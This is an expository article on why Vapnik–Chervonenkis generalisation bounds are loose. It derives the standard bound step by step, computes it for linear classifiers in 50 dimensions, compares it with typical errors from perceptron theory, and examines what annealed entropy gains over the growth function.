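# Why VC generalisation bounds are loose, and what that means for choosing models

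## Training error, true error and three ways of counting labellings

A Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound is a result in statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new ones. It gives an upper limit on how often a classifier will err on new data. The limit depends on the classifier's error on its training data, the number of training examples, and a count of the different ways in which the learning algorithm's candidate classifiers could have labelled those examples. It holds for any source of data, as long as the examples are independent. In practice, it is usually far above the error measured on new data.

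Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the first bound of this kind in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They had announced it in a three-page note in 1968, and Bottou points out in *In hindsight* (2013) that they already justified the mathematics there by the needs of learning algorithms.

A classifier here is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every input, such as 0 for not spam and 1 for spam. A learning algorithm looks at m training examples (inputs with their correct labels) and picks one classifier from a fixed set, called the class. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same distribution wrong. We can't compute the true error because we don't know the distribution, so generalisation theory studies how to infer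 it from the training error.

### A limit from fresh examples

The easy case sets the standard for the others. Suppose someone trains a classifier, then collects 500 new examples and finds that it gets 8 of them wrong, an observed error of 1.6%. How high could the true error be?

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each new example as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability p, the true error. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution. The 95% limit is the largest p for which a result this good is still reasonably likely, meaning the largest p with

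$$\sum_{j=0}^{8}\binom{500}{j}p^j(1-p)^{500-j}\;\ge\;0.05.$$

The upper bound on the true error is about 2.9%. If the true error were any higher, the chance of 8 errors or fewer would be less than one in twenty. This held-out bound doesn't depend on the class, so the calculation is the same for a straight line and an enormous neural network. Langford describes the bound as essentially perfectly tight, since for a classifier whose true error is not too small it fails about as often as the chosen confidence level allows.

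Textbooks often replace the exact calculation with a formula that needs no computer. At confidence 1 − δ, it adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the observed error, where m is now the number of test examples. For 8 errors in 500 that gives 7.1%, about two and a half times the exact limit at the same confidence. The formula is loose here because it ignores that the observed error varies much less when the true error is near zero than when it is near one half. The gap is much smaller for error rates further from zero. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 at 90% confidence, a two-sided version of the formula gives a range of 0.26 to 0.50, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47.

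The held-out bound has one condition beyond independence. The learner must commit to the classifier before seeing any of the test examples.

### Why the same calculation fails on the training data

Training examples break that condition by definition, and the effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label every input by tossing a fair coin, so each has a true error of 50%. On the same 20 training examples, any particular classifier gets 3 or fewer wrong with probability 0.0013, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 72%. When that happens, an algorithm that picks the lowest training error will choose such a classifier. The binomial limit for 3 errors in 20 is 34%, well below the classifier's true error of 50%.

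The arithmetic is fine, but it applies to a classifier fixed in advance. Here the sample determined both the training error and the choice of classifier, and the lecture slides *Statistical Machine Learning* give this dependence as the reason for needing something stronger. We need uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for all classifiers in the class at once. Then it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks, or how.

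For a finite class, we can get limits that hold for all N classifiers at once by giving each classifier its own binomial limit with failure probability at most δ/N. By the union bound, the chance that any limit fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. For the 1,000 coin-tossers, with δ = 0.05, each limit has a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, and the limit for 3 errors in 20 rises from 34% to about 60%. This limit is correct but useless, as one might expect when the classifier did well only by luck.

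Making the bound hold for all N classifiers at once changes ln(1/δ) to ln(N/δ) in the formulas, so the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. But most interesting classes are infinite. A line in the plane, for example, can sit in infinitely many positions, which makes ln N infinite.

The way out is that a finite sample can't distinguish most of those positions. Two lines that split the sample in the same way make exactly the same errors on it, so one can count splits and forget about lines. (Two such lines can still have different true errors. The proof of the VC bound gets round this with a ghost sample, an imaginary second sample that stands in for the true error.)

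### Labellings, shattering and VC dimension

A labelling of a sample is an assignment of 0 or 1 to each of its points, produced by some classifier in the class. There are $2^m$ possible assignments for m points, and we want to know how many of them the class can produce.

A threshold classifier on a line outputs 1 for every number up to some cutoff and 0 beyond it. Its labelling of m distinct points depends only on how many of them lie at or below the cutoff, so there are m + 1 possible labellings. For 20 points, that is 21 labellings out of more than a million conceivable ones.

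A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no cutoff gives the left point a 0 and the right point a 1. Their VC dimension is therefore 1.

Lines in the plane, where either side can be labelled 1, are more flexible. Three points at the corners of a triangle can receive all 8 labellings, but no four points can receive all 16. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, which rules out two labellings. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them, which also rules out two. The maximum for four points is therefore 14, and the VC dimension is 3.

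The number of labellings also depends on where the points lie. Three points on a common line get only 6 labellings, because no line can separate the middle one from the other two. This doesn't lower the VC dimension, which is defined by whether the class shatters *some* set of d points. The VC dimension therefore doesn't reflect the smaller number of labellings possible on a particular data set.

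Linear classifiers in k-dimensional space have VC dimension k + 1, or k if the separating plane has to pass through the origin. Some classes have infinite VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the example of all open subsets of an interval, which can pick out any combination of points from any finite set in the interval.

### Three ways of averaging the count

Write N for the number of labellings that the class produces on one particular sample of m points. N depends on where the points fell, so a general theory has to summarise it somehow, and there are three standard ways of doing so:

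- the VC entropy, $H(m)=\mathbb{E}\ln N$, the expected logarithm of the count;
- the annealed entropy, $H_{ann}(m)=\ln \mathbb{E}N$, the logarithm of the expected count;
- $G(m)=\ln\max N$, the logarithm of the growth function, where the maximum runs over all possible samples of m points.

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) uses "growth function" for the logarithm of the count, while the 1971 paper uses it for the count itself.

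The first two quantities involve an expectation over the data distribution, which is unknown. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, give this as the reason for moving to the growth function, which depends only on the class and covers every distribution at once. The usual term for such a result is distribution-free. It comes at a cost, which a chain of inequalities makes visible. For m ≥ d,

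$$H(m)\;\le\;H_{ann}(m)\;\le\;G(m)\;\le\;d\left(\ln\frac{m}{d}+1\right).$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the mean of the logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the mean. The second step holds because the average of N cannot exceed its maximum.

The third step is the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which states that a class of VC dimension d produces at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ labellings on m points. The idea of the proof is to set the last point aside and argue by induction. Let a be the number of labellings of the other m − 1 points that extend to the last point in only one way, and b the number that extend in both ways. The total on all m points is a + 2b, which is best read as (a + b) + b. Now a + b counts labellings of m − 1 points by a class of dimension at most d. The b labellings on their own can shatter at most d − 1 points, because the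 last point can always join any set they shatter. Apply the lemma to both parts, add the two sums of binomial coefficients with Pascal's rule, and the claim for m points comes out. A little algebra then finishes the chain:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\le\left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^{d}\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^{i}=\left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^{d}\left(1+\frac{d}{m}\right)^{m}\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

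For thresholds the lemma is exact, giving the correct count of 1 + m. For lines and four points it gives 15, while the true count is 14. The 1971 paper had a weaker bound of $m^{d+1}+1$, which for thresholds on 100 points allows 10,001 labellings instead of 101. Bottou credits the better bound, which is optimal, to Norbert Sauer's 1972 paper.

For example, suppose the classifiers are lines in the plane, and the distribution puts about 79% of its probability along one straight line and scatters the rest over the plane. Three random points all land on that line about half the time, in which case N is 6, and otherwise N is 8. This gives H(3) ≈ 1.936, H_ann(3) ≈ 1.946 and G(3) ≈ 2.079, while the last expression in the chain is exactly 3. Most of the loss in this example comes at the final step, though three points are too few to show much about larger samples.

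### What each count guarantees

Vapnik organises his theory around the limit of each of these quantities divided by m as m grows. He wants to know whether empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the lowest training error, is consistent. It is consistent if the chosen classifier's true error and training error both approach the lowest true error in the class as the data accumulate.

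A learning algorithm can be consistent for a trivial reason. Veganzones (2009), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, gives the example of adding to a poor class one classifier that beats all the others on every input. The algorithm will always choose that classifier, whatever else the class contains. To exclude such cases, the theory requires consistency to survive the removal of the best classifiers from the class. Consistency in this stricter sense is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which true error must not exceed training error by much for any classifier in the class. Vapnik concludes that any analysis of choosing the classifier with the lowest training error has to be a worst-case analysis over the class. This matters for looseness because a classifier that no sensible algorithm would choose can still prevent uniform convergence.

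Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that training and true error converge uniformly, in both directions, under the given distribution if and only if **H(m)/m → 0**. The condition is necessary because, if H(m)/m settles at a positive value, the counting lemma implies that the class shatters a fixed fraction of the points in a typical large sample. The class can fit any labels on those points, so a low training error there is no evidence of a low true error. Vapnik treats this condition, slightly modified for the one-directional case, as the minimum that any machine minimising training error must meet. The condition doesn't give a rate of convergence.

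**H_ann(m)/m → 0** is sufficient for what Vapnik calls fast convergence under the given distribution. This means the probability that the chosen classifier is worse than the best one by more than ε falls exponentially in m, like $e^{-c\varepsilon^2 m}$ for some constant c > 0. In a footnote, Vapnik called it an open question whether the condition is also necessary.

The answer already existed. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (1999), in *A sharp concentration inequality with applications*, showed that the first inequality in the chain has a converse,

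$$H_{ann}(m)\;\le\;\frac{H(m)}{\ln 2}\;\approx\;1.44\,H(m),$$

for every class and every distribution. If either ratio goes to zero, so does the other, and the first two conditions are the same condition. (Learning can still be slow in the everyday sense. The exponential decay sets in only once the entropy per example is small compared with ε², and that can take a very long time.) The practical consequence is that the step from H to H_ann can never lose more than 44%. If a bound counts far too many labellings for the data at hand, the fault lies further along the chain.

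The condition **G(m)/m → 0** is necessary and sufficient for consistency under every distribution, and it also guarantees fast convergence. It holds exactly when the VC dimension d is finite, because G(m) either equals m ln 2 for every m or is eventually at most d(ln(m/d) + 1). Growth at an intermediate rate, such as √m, is impossible. For a linear classifier through the origin in 50 dimensions with 2,000 examples, the second expression is about 234, compared with 1,386 for a class that can produce every labelling.

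All three conditions concern the limit of infinite data, so a class can satisfy the strictest of them and still have a useless guarantee at every practical sample size.

### Four things people mean by "loose"

Complaints about VC bounds tend to run together several faults that don't imply one another.

A bound is vacuous when its limit on the error is 1 or more, or no better than guessing. *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* (Bottou, 2014) describes a convolutional network with 60,000 adjustable parameters that had a median test error of 0.14 after training on 500 images of handwritten digits. Since the class can produce every labelling of that much data, the standard argument gives an upper limit of 1.25 on a quantity that can't exceed 1.

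A bound may also be informative but numerically too high. As a mild example, the textbook formula for held-out data gives 7.1% where the exact calculation gives 2.9%. Whether this matters depends on the use, because someone who needs an error below 5% would reject the classifier on the first figure and accept it on the second.

A bound can also shrink too slowly as the number of examples, m, grows. This is worse than being loose by a constant factor, because the bound becomes relatively looser with more data. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on m held-out examples. The exact 95% upper limit on its true error is then about 3/m, while the limit from the textbook formula shrinks only like 1/√m. At 500 examples the two limits are 0.6% and 5.5%, a ratio of 9. At 50,000 they are 0.006% and 0.55%, a ratio of 91.

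Finally, a bound may rank models wrongly. This is the fault that matters in structural risk minimisation, which chooses among nested classes by minimising training error plus a capacity penalty taken from a VC bound. It has little to do with the other three faults. Suppose two models have true errors of 4% and 4.5%. Upper bounds of 120% and 150% are vacuous but rank the models correctly, whereas bounds of 5.2% and 5.0% are tight but lead to choosing the worse model.

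## Deriving the bound and computing it for a given problem

A linear classifier through the origin in 50 dimensions gets all 2,000 of its training examples right. At 95% confidence, the two standard VC formulas give upper limits of 37% and 55% on its true error. If the inputs are Gaussian and the correct labels come from a plane through the origin, the true error is typically between 1% and 2%.

The formulas come from a seven-step proof. Each step replaces a quantity with one at least as large, so we can ask how much each step adds to the bound.

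Let $R(f)$ be the true error of a classifier f, $\hat R(f)$ its training error, and $\hat f$ the classifier that the learning algorithm picks. We want an ε that $|R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)|$ exceeds with probability at most δ.

### Steps 1 to 3: from one classifier to a finite list

Step 1 is to bound the chosen classifier by the worst one in the class:

$$P\big(|R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;P\big(\max_{f}|R(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\big).$$

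The right-hand side no longer depends on $\hat f$, so the rest of the proof is the same whether the learning algorithm maximises the margin or picks any plane that fits. The maximum also runs over every plane through the origin, including those that get about half of the examples wrong.

Step 2 replaces the true error of f with $\hat R'(f)$, its error on the ghost sample, which is m further examples from the same distribution.

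Suppose the training sample is a bad one, meaning that some classifier f* has a true error more than ε above its training error. The ghost sample played no part in singling out f*, so the number of errors f* makes on it follows a binomial distribution with mean $mR(f^*)$. A binomial count is at least its mean, rounded down, at least half of the time. So with probability at least 1/2 the ghost error of f* is above $R(f^*)-1/m$, and then its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε − 1/m. The same argument works if the training error is too high instead of too low. Bad training samples are therefore at most twice as common as pairs of samples on which some classifier shows such a gap:

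$$P\big(\max_f|R(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2\,P\big(\max_f|\hat R'(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon-\tfrac1m\big).$$

The factor of 2 and the 1/m loosen the bound only slightly. The ghost sample loosens it more, in two less visible ways. We now have to count labellings of 2m points instead of m. The ghost error also fluctuates as much as the training error does, so the gap between the two samples' errors tends to be larger than the gap between one sample's error and the true error.

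Step 3 swaps examples at random between the two samples. All 2m examples are independent draws from one distribution, so shuffling them doesn't change any probability. We can therefore draw the 2m examples first and then choose at random which m of them form the training sample. This step is an equality, so it doesn't loosen the bound.

Once we fix the 2m examples, the only randomness left is the split, and a classifier matters only through its pattern of errors on those examples. Their correct labels are fixed, so the class produces exactly as many error patterns as labellings. This number is finite even if the class is infinite.

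### Steps 4 and 5: adding up the chances

How long is the list? For planes through the origin the answer is exact. Opper (1998), in *On the Annealed VC Entropy for Margin Classifiers*, gives the number of labellings of n points as

$$N=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i},$$

wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position (here, no 50 of them on a common plane through the origin). With n = 4,000 and d = 50 this is about $10^{114}$. That is a tiny fraction of the $10^{1204}$ conceivable labellings, but it is still a lot of events to keep under control at once.

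Step 4 is the union bound. The chance that at least one of the N patterns has a gap above t = ε − 1/m is at most the sum of their individual chances. The sum would be close to the true probability if the events were rare and roughly independent, but they are far from independent. If a plane turns just enough to pass over one of the 4,000 examples, the new pattern of labels differs from the old one at a single point. When a particular split gives the old pattern a large gap, the new one almost certainly has a large gap too, yet the sum includes both chances in full.

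Step 5 limits the chance for a single pattern. Say a classifier gets K of the 2m examples wrong. The number of those K that land in the training half follows a hypergeometric distribution, like drawing marbles from an urn without putting them back. For every K, the chance of a gap above t is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{m^2t^2}{m+1}\right)\;\approx\;2\,e^{-mt^2}.$$

The inequality has to hold for every K, including K = m, where the classifier gets half of the examples wrong and the gap varies most from split to split. The inequality is therefore far too loose for classifiers that make few errors. For example, a classifier that gets 40 of the 4,000 examples wrong has no training errors only if all 40 fall into the ghost half, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. The gap is then 40/2,000 = 0.02, and the inequality guarantees only that the probability of a gap that large is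 at most 0.90.

### Steps 6 and 7: removing the data distribution

Multiplying the factor of 2 from step 2, the number of patterns from step 4 and the tail from step 5 gives $4N e^{-mt^2}$ for one particular set of 2m points. N can depend on where the points fell, so we average over that. The average of N is exp H_ann(2m) by definition, and the result is

$$P\big(\max_f|R(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;4\exp\Big(H_{ann}(2m)-m\big(\varepsilon-\tfrac1m\big)^2\Big).$$

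Opper states this inequality without the small 1/m correction, as does Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*.

The right-hand side depends on the data distribution only through the annealed entropy H_ann(2m). The rest consists of the sample size, the chosen ε and constants. By this point, the bound no longer depends on how noisy the labels are or how far apart the two classes lie.

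Step 6 replaces H_ann(2m), which uses the average count, with G(2m), which uses the largest possible count. This removes the last dependence on the distribution, so the bound is now distribution-free. Vapnik describes an intermediate approach that takes the maximum only over distributions one has some reason to expect, but he adds that no one has found a general method for evaluating it.

Step 7 replaces G(2m) by the Sauer–Shelah formula, d(ln(2m/d) + 1), which needs only the VC dimension.

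In the example these two steps are nearly free. The count for planes is the same for every sample in general position, so for any smooth distribution of inputs the average equals the maximum and step 6 loses nothing. The logarithm of the exact count is 262.2. The Sauer–Shelah sum of binomial coefficients gives 265.9, and the simplified formula gives 269.1. So whatever makes the bound 20 or 30 times too high for this classifier, it isn't the counting of labellings by their VC dimension. (For other classes and distributions step 6 can lose a great deal.)

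### The two standard formulas

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. It is convenient to collect everything into one quantity,

$$E=\frac{\ln 4+G(2m)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

and the answer is ε = 1/m + √E. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\frac1m+\sqrt{E}.$$

This is called the absolute bound because it limits the difference between the two errors. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, call it "Vapnik's pessimistic bound". In Vapnik's book, script E stands for four times the quantity above, so his formulas look different but give the same numbers (apart from the 1/m).

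The weakness of the absolute form comes from step 5. With 2,000 examples, the standard deviation of the training error is about 1.1 percentage points for a classifier with a true error of 50%, but about 0.3 for one with a true error of 1.5%. Vapnik points out that high-error classifiers have the largest deviations, so they determine ε for all the others.

His remedy is to divide each deviation by something that shrinks with the error. The natural choice is the standard deviation, which is proportional to √(R(1 − R)), but he finds the resulting probability hard to bound well. Dividing by √R is easier and almost the same thing when R is small. The corresponding theorem is

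$$P\left(\max_f\frac{R(f)-\hat R(f)}{\sqrt{R(f)}}>\varepsilon\right)\;\le\;4\exp\left(H_{ann}(2m)-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{4}\right).$$

Steps 6 and 7 apply as before. Setting the right-hand side to δ now gives ε = 2√E, so every classifier satisfies $R\le\hat R+2\sqrt{E R}$. This is a quadratic inequality in √R, and solving it gives the relative bound:

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+2E\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{\text{training error}}{E}}\right).$$

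With no training errors, the relative bound is 4E and the absolute bound is about √E. The factor of 4 makes the relative bound larger when m is small. Since E shrinks roughly like 1/m, it becomes the smaller of the two once m is large enough to bring E below about 1/16.

### Computing the bound

For m = 2,000, d = 50 and δ = 0.05, the calculation goes as follows.

The capacity term G(2m) is at most 50(ln 80 + 1) = 269.1, and the other two terms are ln 4 = 1.4 and ln 20 = 3.0. The three terms sum to 273.5, and dividing by 2,000 gives E = 0.137. The absolute bound is 0 + 0.0005 + √0.137 = **0.370**, and the relative bound is 4 × 0.137 = **0.547**. Leboeuf and colleagues use the same m, d and δ in their numerical comparison and report the same two values.

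More than 98% of E comes from the capacity term, so the confidence level has little effect. Raising it from 95% to 99.9999% increases the absolute bound from 0.370 to 0.378. The factor of 4 in front of the exponential, from steps 2 and 5, has even less effect. Using the exact count of labellings instead of the Sauer–Shelah formula lowers the bound to 0.366.

Which form is better depends on the sample size and the training error. If we ignore the 1/m, a few lines of algebra show that the relative form is smaller exactly when

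$$\text{training error}+\sqrt E<\tfrac14,$$

that is, when the absolute bound is below 25%. At the crossover both forms give 25%. With 50 dimensions and no training errors, this happens at about 5,100 examples. With a training error of 10% it takes about 17,000.

The class must be fixed before seeing the training data, a condition that is easy to violate in practice. If someone starts with 1,000 features and uses the training data to select the best 50, d = 50 is wrong, because the class isn't just the planes in those 50 dimensions. Opper makes the same point about margins. A large margin can lower the VC dimension a lot, but one can't use the margin found on the training data in this bound, because the class would then depend on the sample.

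Each of the two bounds fails with probability up to δ, so if we take the smaller one after looking at the training error, we should compute each with δ/2. Here this raises the bound from 0.370 to 0.371.

### Why other sources give different numbers

Anyone who looks up "the VC bound" will find several versions with different constants, and the differences are not small. MLweb's *My first VC bound based on the VC-dimension* adds

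$$2\sqrt{\frac2m\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac2\delta\right)}$$

to the training error. On the running example that is 1.04, which is vacuous. The 1971 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis has $e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$ where the version above has $e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$. Combined with the modern count of labellings it gives 1.05, and with their own weaker count it gives 1.31.

Comparing the proofs shows where the 1/8 comes from. In step 2 they used Chebyshev's inequality, which guaranteed a gap of only ε/2 between the two samples instead of ε − 1/m. The exponent depends on the square of the gap, so this reduces it by a factor of 4. In step 5 they used a tail of $2e^{-mt^2/2}$, which reduces it by another factor of 2. Vapnik recounts that the constant improved to 1/4 in 1979 and then to 1, in a proof that Bottou showed him in 1991 and that Parrondo and Van den Broeck also found.

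The tail inequality in step 5 relies on the fact that the split draws without replacement. Leboeuf and colleagues recover the absolute bound from their own proof using Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use this fact, and get an extra factor of √2. On the running example, that would give 0.52 instead of 0.37.

We can compare the bound with the exact answer for one class, threshold classifiers on a line, when every correct label is 0. The errors of a threshold are then the points at or below its cutoff, so the largest gap between training and true error is the largest distance between the empirical distribution function and the true one. In 1933 Kolmogorov derived the distribution of this distance for large samples from any continuous distribution. With 2,000 examples, the distance stays below 3.0 percentage points 95% of the time.

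The VC formula, using the exact count of 4,001 labellings, gives 8.0 points. Steps 6 and 7 add no looseness here, and step 1 doesn't contribute because both figures are for the worst classifier in the class. So the factor of 2.6 comes from steps 2 to 5.

The exponent accounts for a factor of about 1.4, because it is $m\varepsilon^2$ in the VC bound and $2m\varepsilon^2$ in Kolmogorov's result. (Devroye obtained $2m\varepsilon^2$ for general classes in 1988, but with a larger capacity term that, according to Vapnik, makes the bound worse in the cases that matter in practice.) Most of the rest comes from the union bound over the 4,001 labellings, whose events overlap almost completely. A factor of 2.6 is mild, but thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1.

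### The true error one would expect

How well the classifier in the running example performs depends on the data, but physicists have worked this out for a standard model using methods they had developed for disordered materials. In this model, the inputs are Gaussian with independent components, and a hidden "teacher" plane through the origin determines the correct labels. The learner sees m labelled examples in d dimensions and picks a plane.

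In this model, the learned plane and the teacher plane disagree on inputs that fall in the wedge between them, so the true error is the angle between the planes divided by 180°. As m and d grow with m/d fixed, this error stops varying from sample to sample, so one can speak of its typical value.

For m much larger than d, Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, list these results:

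- 0.625·d/m for a plane picked at random from all those with no training errors;
- 0.5005·d/m for the plane with the largest margin;
- 0.442·d/m for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the best that any method can do.

With m/d = 40, the three values are 1.6%, 1.25% and 1.1%. The random plane's value is √2 times the optimum, and *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) derives the same limiting ratio for a model with noisy labels.

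The physicists' calculations originally relied on the replica method, which isn't rigorous. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, proved the error formula for classifiers that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. These include support vector machines and logistic regression. They also trained such classifiers in 1,000 dimensions, and the measured errors matched the formula.

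The values above are approximate because they are for the limit of infinitely many dimensions, and this problem has fifty. Buhot and colleagues simulated the Bayes-optimal classifier at finite sizes and found its error slightly below the limiting value, so the values here are, if anything, a little too high.

The absolute bound is therefore 24 times the error of a randomly chosen consistent plane and 30 times the error of the largest-margin one. The learned plane is typically about 3° from the teacher, whereas a true error of 37% would correspond to an angle of 67°.

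The ratio gets worse with more data:

| Examples (m) | Absolute bound | Relative bound | Typical true error, random consistent plane | Smaller bound ÷ typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.641 | 1.63 | 0.063 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.370 | 0.547 | 0.016 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 0.253 | 0.255 | 0.0063 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 0.139 | 0.078 | 0.0016 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.00016 | 64 |

Up to about 5,000 examples, the absolute bound is smaller than the relative one, but it shrinks only like 1/√m (with a logarithm), while the real error shrinks like 1/m. Beyond that, the relative bound is smaller and shrinks at nearly the same rate as the real error, so the ratio of the bound to the error grows only because of the logarithm. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% takes about 33,000 examples with the relative bound, while in the Gaussian model roughly 600 are enough for a typical error of 5%.

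Only part of the gap comes from the proof. The bound also has to hold for every distribution and every consistent plane, and Gaussian inputs with noise-free labels are an easy case. Leboeuf and colleagues give (d/m) ln(m/d) as the optimal rate for classifiers without training errors. In the example, that rate is about 9% before any constant factor. This is far below 37%, but it means even a very good distribution-free bound would probably stay well above 1.6%.

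### Which step loses what

Bottou opens his chapter on making VC bounds accurate by listing five possible causes of their poor numerical performance. These causes correspond closely to the steps of the proof. None of them corresponds to step 3, which is exact. None corresponds to step 5 either, though Bottou suggests replacing its tail inequality with tabulated exact values, which can help a lot when errors are rare.

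Leboeuf and colleagues examined the inequalities that remain in their own, tighter proof and reached a similar conclusion. They consider the loss from the ghost-sample lemma negligible, because its constant enters only through a logarithm. They think the significant losses come from the steps that introduce the growth function: the union bound, which replaces the worst classifier with a sum over all labellings, and the step from an expected count to the largest one. For planes in general position the second step loses nothing, so the union bound is probably the main source of looseness.

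| Step | What it replaces | Effect on the running example | Cause on Bottou's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Worst classifier in the class | The classifier actually chosen | Covers every plane, including those with about 50% error | Uniform bounds cover all classifiers, including ones that perform badly |
| 2. Ghost sample | The true error | Adds 0.0005 directly; raises the capacity term from 234 to 269; halves the exponent | The lemma linking the two samples is conservative |
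| 3. Random swapping | The fixed split into two samples | None (an equality) | None |
| 4. Union bound | The chance that any labelling has a large gap | Adds up about $10^{114}$ heavily overlapping events | The union bound is accurate only for rare, nearly independent events |
| 5. Tail inequality | The exact chance for one labelling | For 40 errors in 4,000, gives 0.90 where the exact chance is about $10^{-12}$ | Not on the list |
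| 6. Growth function | The expected number of labellings | None for planes in general position | Real data may behave better than the worst distribution |
| 7. Sauer–Shelah formula | The growth function | Raises the capacity term from 262 to 269 and the bound from 0.366 to 0.370 | The VC dimension gives only an upper limit on the count |

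## Replacing the growth function by the annealed entropy

Step 6 of the proof replaces the expected number of labellings on 2m points with the largest possible number. On the running example, this does not loosen the bound. On other data it can multiply the capacity term by more than ten, and for some classes it makes a usable bound vacuous.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, attribute the looseness of VC bounds to three worst cases: the hardest target, the hardest distribution of inputs, and the worst classifier among those that fit the data. A bound based on the annealed entropy is specific to one input distribution, but it must still hold for every target and every classifier in the class. So even if we knew the entropy exactly, we should expect the bound to be well above the error of a typical classifier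 that fits the data.

The table compares the two counts for five combinations of class and inputs. Each combination has 2,000 training examples, so the counts are for 4,000 points. Each bound is the smaller of the absolute and relative forms, with no training errors and 95% confidence.

| Class and inputs | G(4,000) | H_ann(4,000) | Bound from G | Bound from H_ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes in 50 dimensions, any distribution with a density | 262 | 262 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
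| The same planes, inputs spread over five perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces | 262 | 240 | 0.366 | 0.350 |
| The same planes, inputs on one 10-dimensional subspace | 262 | 62.5 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| The same planes, only 30 different inputs | 262 | 20.8 | 0.366 | 0.050 |
| Regions below a falling curve, inputs uniform on a square | 2,773 | at most 211 | 1.18 | 0.328 |

### Planes through the origin

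The first row rests on the count of labellings from step 4, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take p points in d dimensions and add one more, x. Every labelling of the old points extends to x in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some plane that produces it passes through x, since a slight tilt then puts x on either side. Planes that contain x correspond to planes in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to x. So the labellings that extend both ways are the labellings of the same p points after projection onto those dimensions, and

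$$C(p+1,d)=C(p,d)+C(p,d-1).$$

The recurrence is the same for any points in general position, so every such arrangement has the same count, and we can compute it from a convenient one. We place the points on the curve $(1,t,t^2,\dots,t^{d-1})$. The sign of a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1 then determines which side of the plane each point falls on. This sign changes at most d − 1 times along the curve, and every pattern with at most d − 1 changes is possible. To specify a labelling of 2m points, we choose the first label and then at most d − 1 of the 2m − 1 gaps in which to switch. Adding up the choices gives the formula in step 4.

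This is why step 6 adds no looseness for planes when the inputs have a density. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, conclude that knowing the entropy of such classifiers does little to improve the standard bound.

The count also holds for a classifier that applies a fixed transformation to the inputs and then separates the results with a plane, with the number of transformed features in place of d. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) uses this count to measure how well a transformation supports classification. For example, if the features are all 1,275 products of two of the 50 inputs (squares included), the logarithm of the count on 4,000 points is about 2,500 and the bound is 1.12, and again no distribution with a density gives a smaller bound.

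### Inputs that fill few dimensions

Suppose that 40 of the 50 features are linear combinations of the other 10, so all inputs lie on a 10-dimensional subspace. How a plane through the origin splits the data then depends only on its intersection with that subspace, so Cover's count applies with d = 10. The capacity term falls from 262 to 62.5. The absolute bound falls from 0.366 to 0.183, and the relative bound, now the smaller of the two, is 0.134.

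The true error falls by a larger factor than the bound, though. In the Gaussian model, the typical error of a random consistent plane falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. Using the right dimension lowers the bound but doesn't tighten it, because the bound is now 43 times the typical error, up from 23 times in the full 50 dimensions.

Repeated inputs reduce the count even more. If only 30 different inputs occur and they are linearly independent, the class can produce at most $2^{30}$ labellings however large the sample is, and the bound is 5.0%. If the 30 inputs are equally likely, the 2,000 training examples will almost certainly include all of them, so with noise-free labels the true error is zero.

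The gain from a subspace is also fragile. It disappears if independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one millionth is added in each of the 40 directions perpendicular to the subspace. Multiplying those 40 coordinates by a million makes the noise as large as the signal, and it doesn't change which labellings are possible because planes through the origin stay planes through the origin. The same argument works for noise of any size above zero, so the count is the full one, with logarithm 262. Tiny measurement errors are therefore enough to raise the bound from 0.134 back to 0.366.

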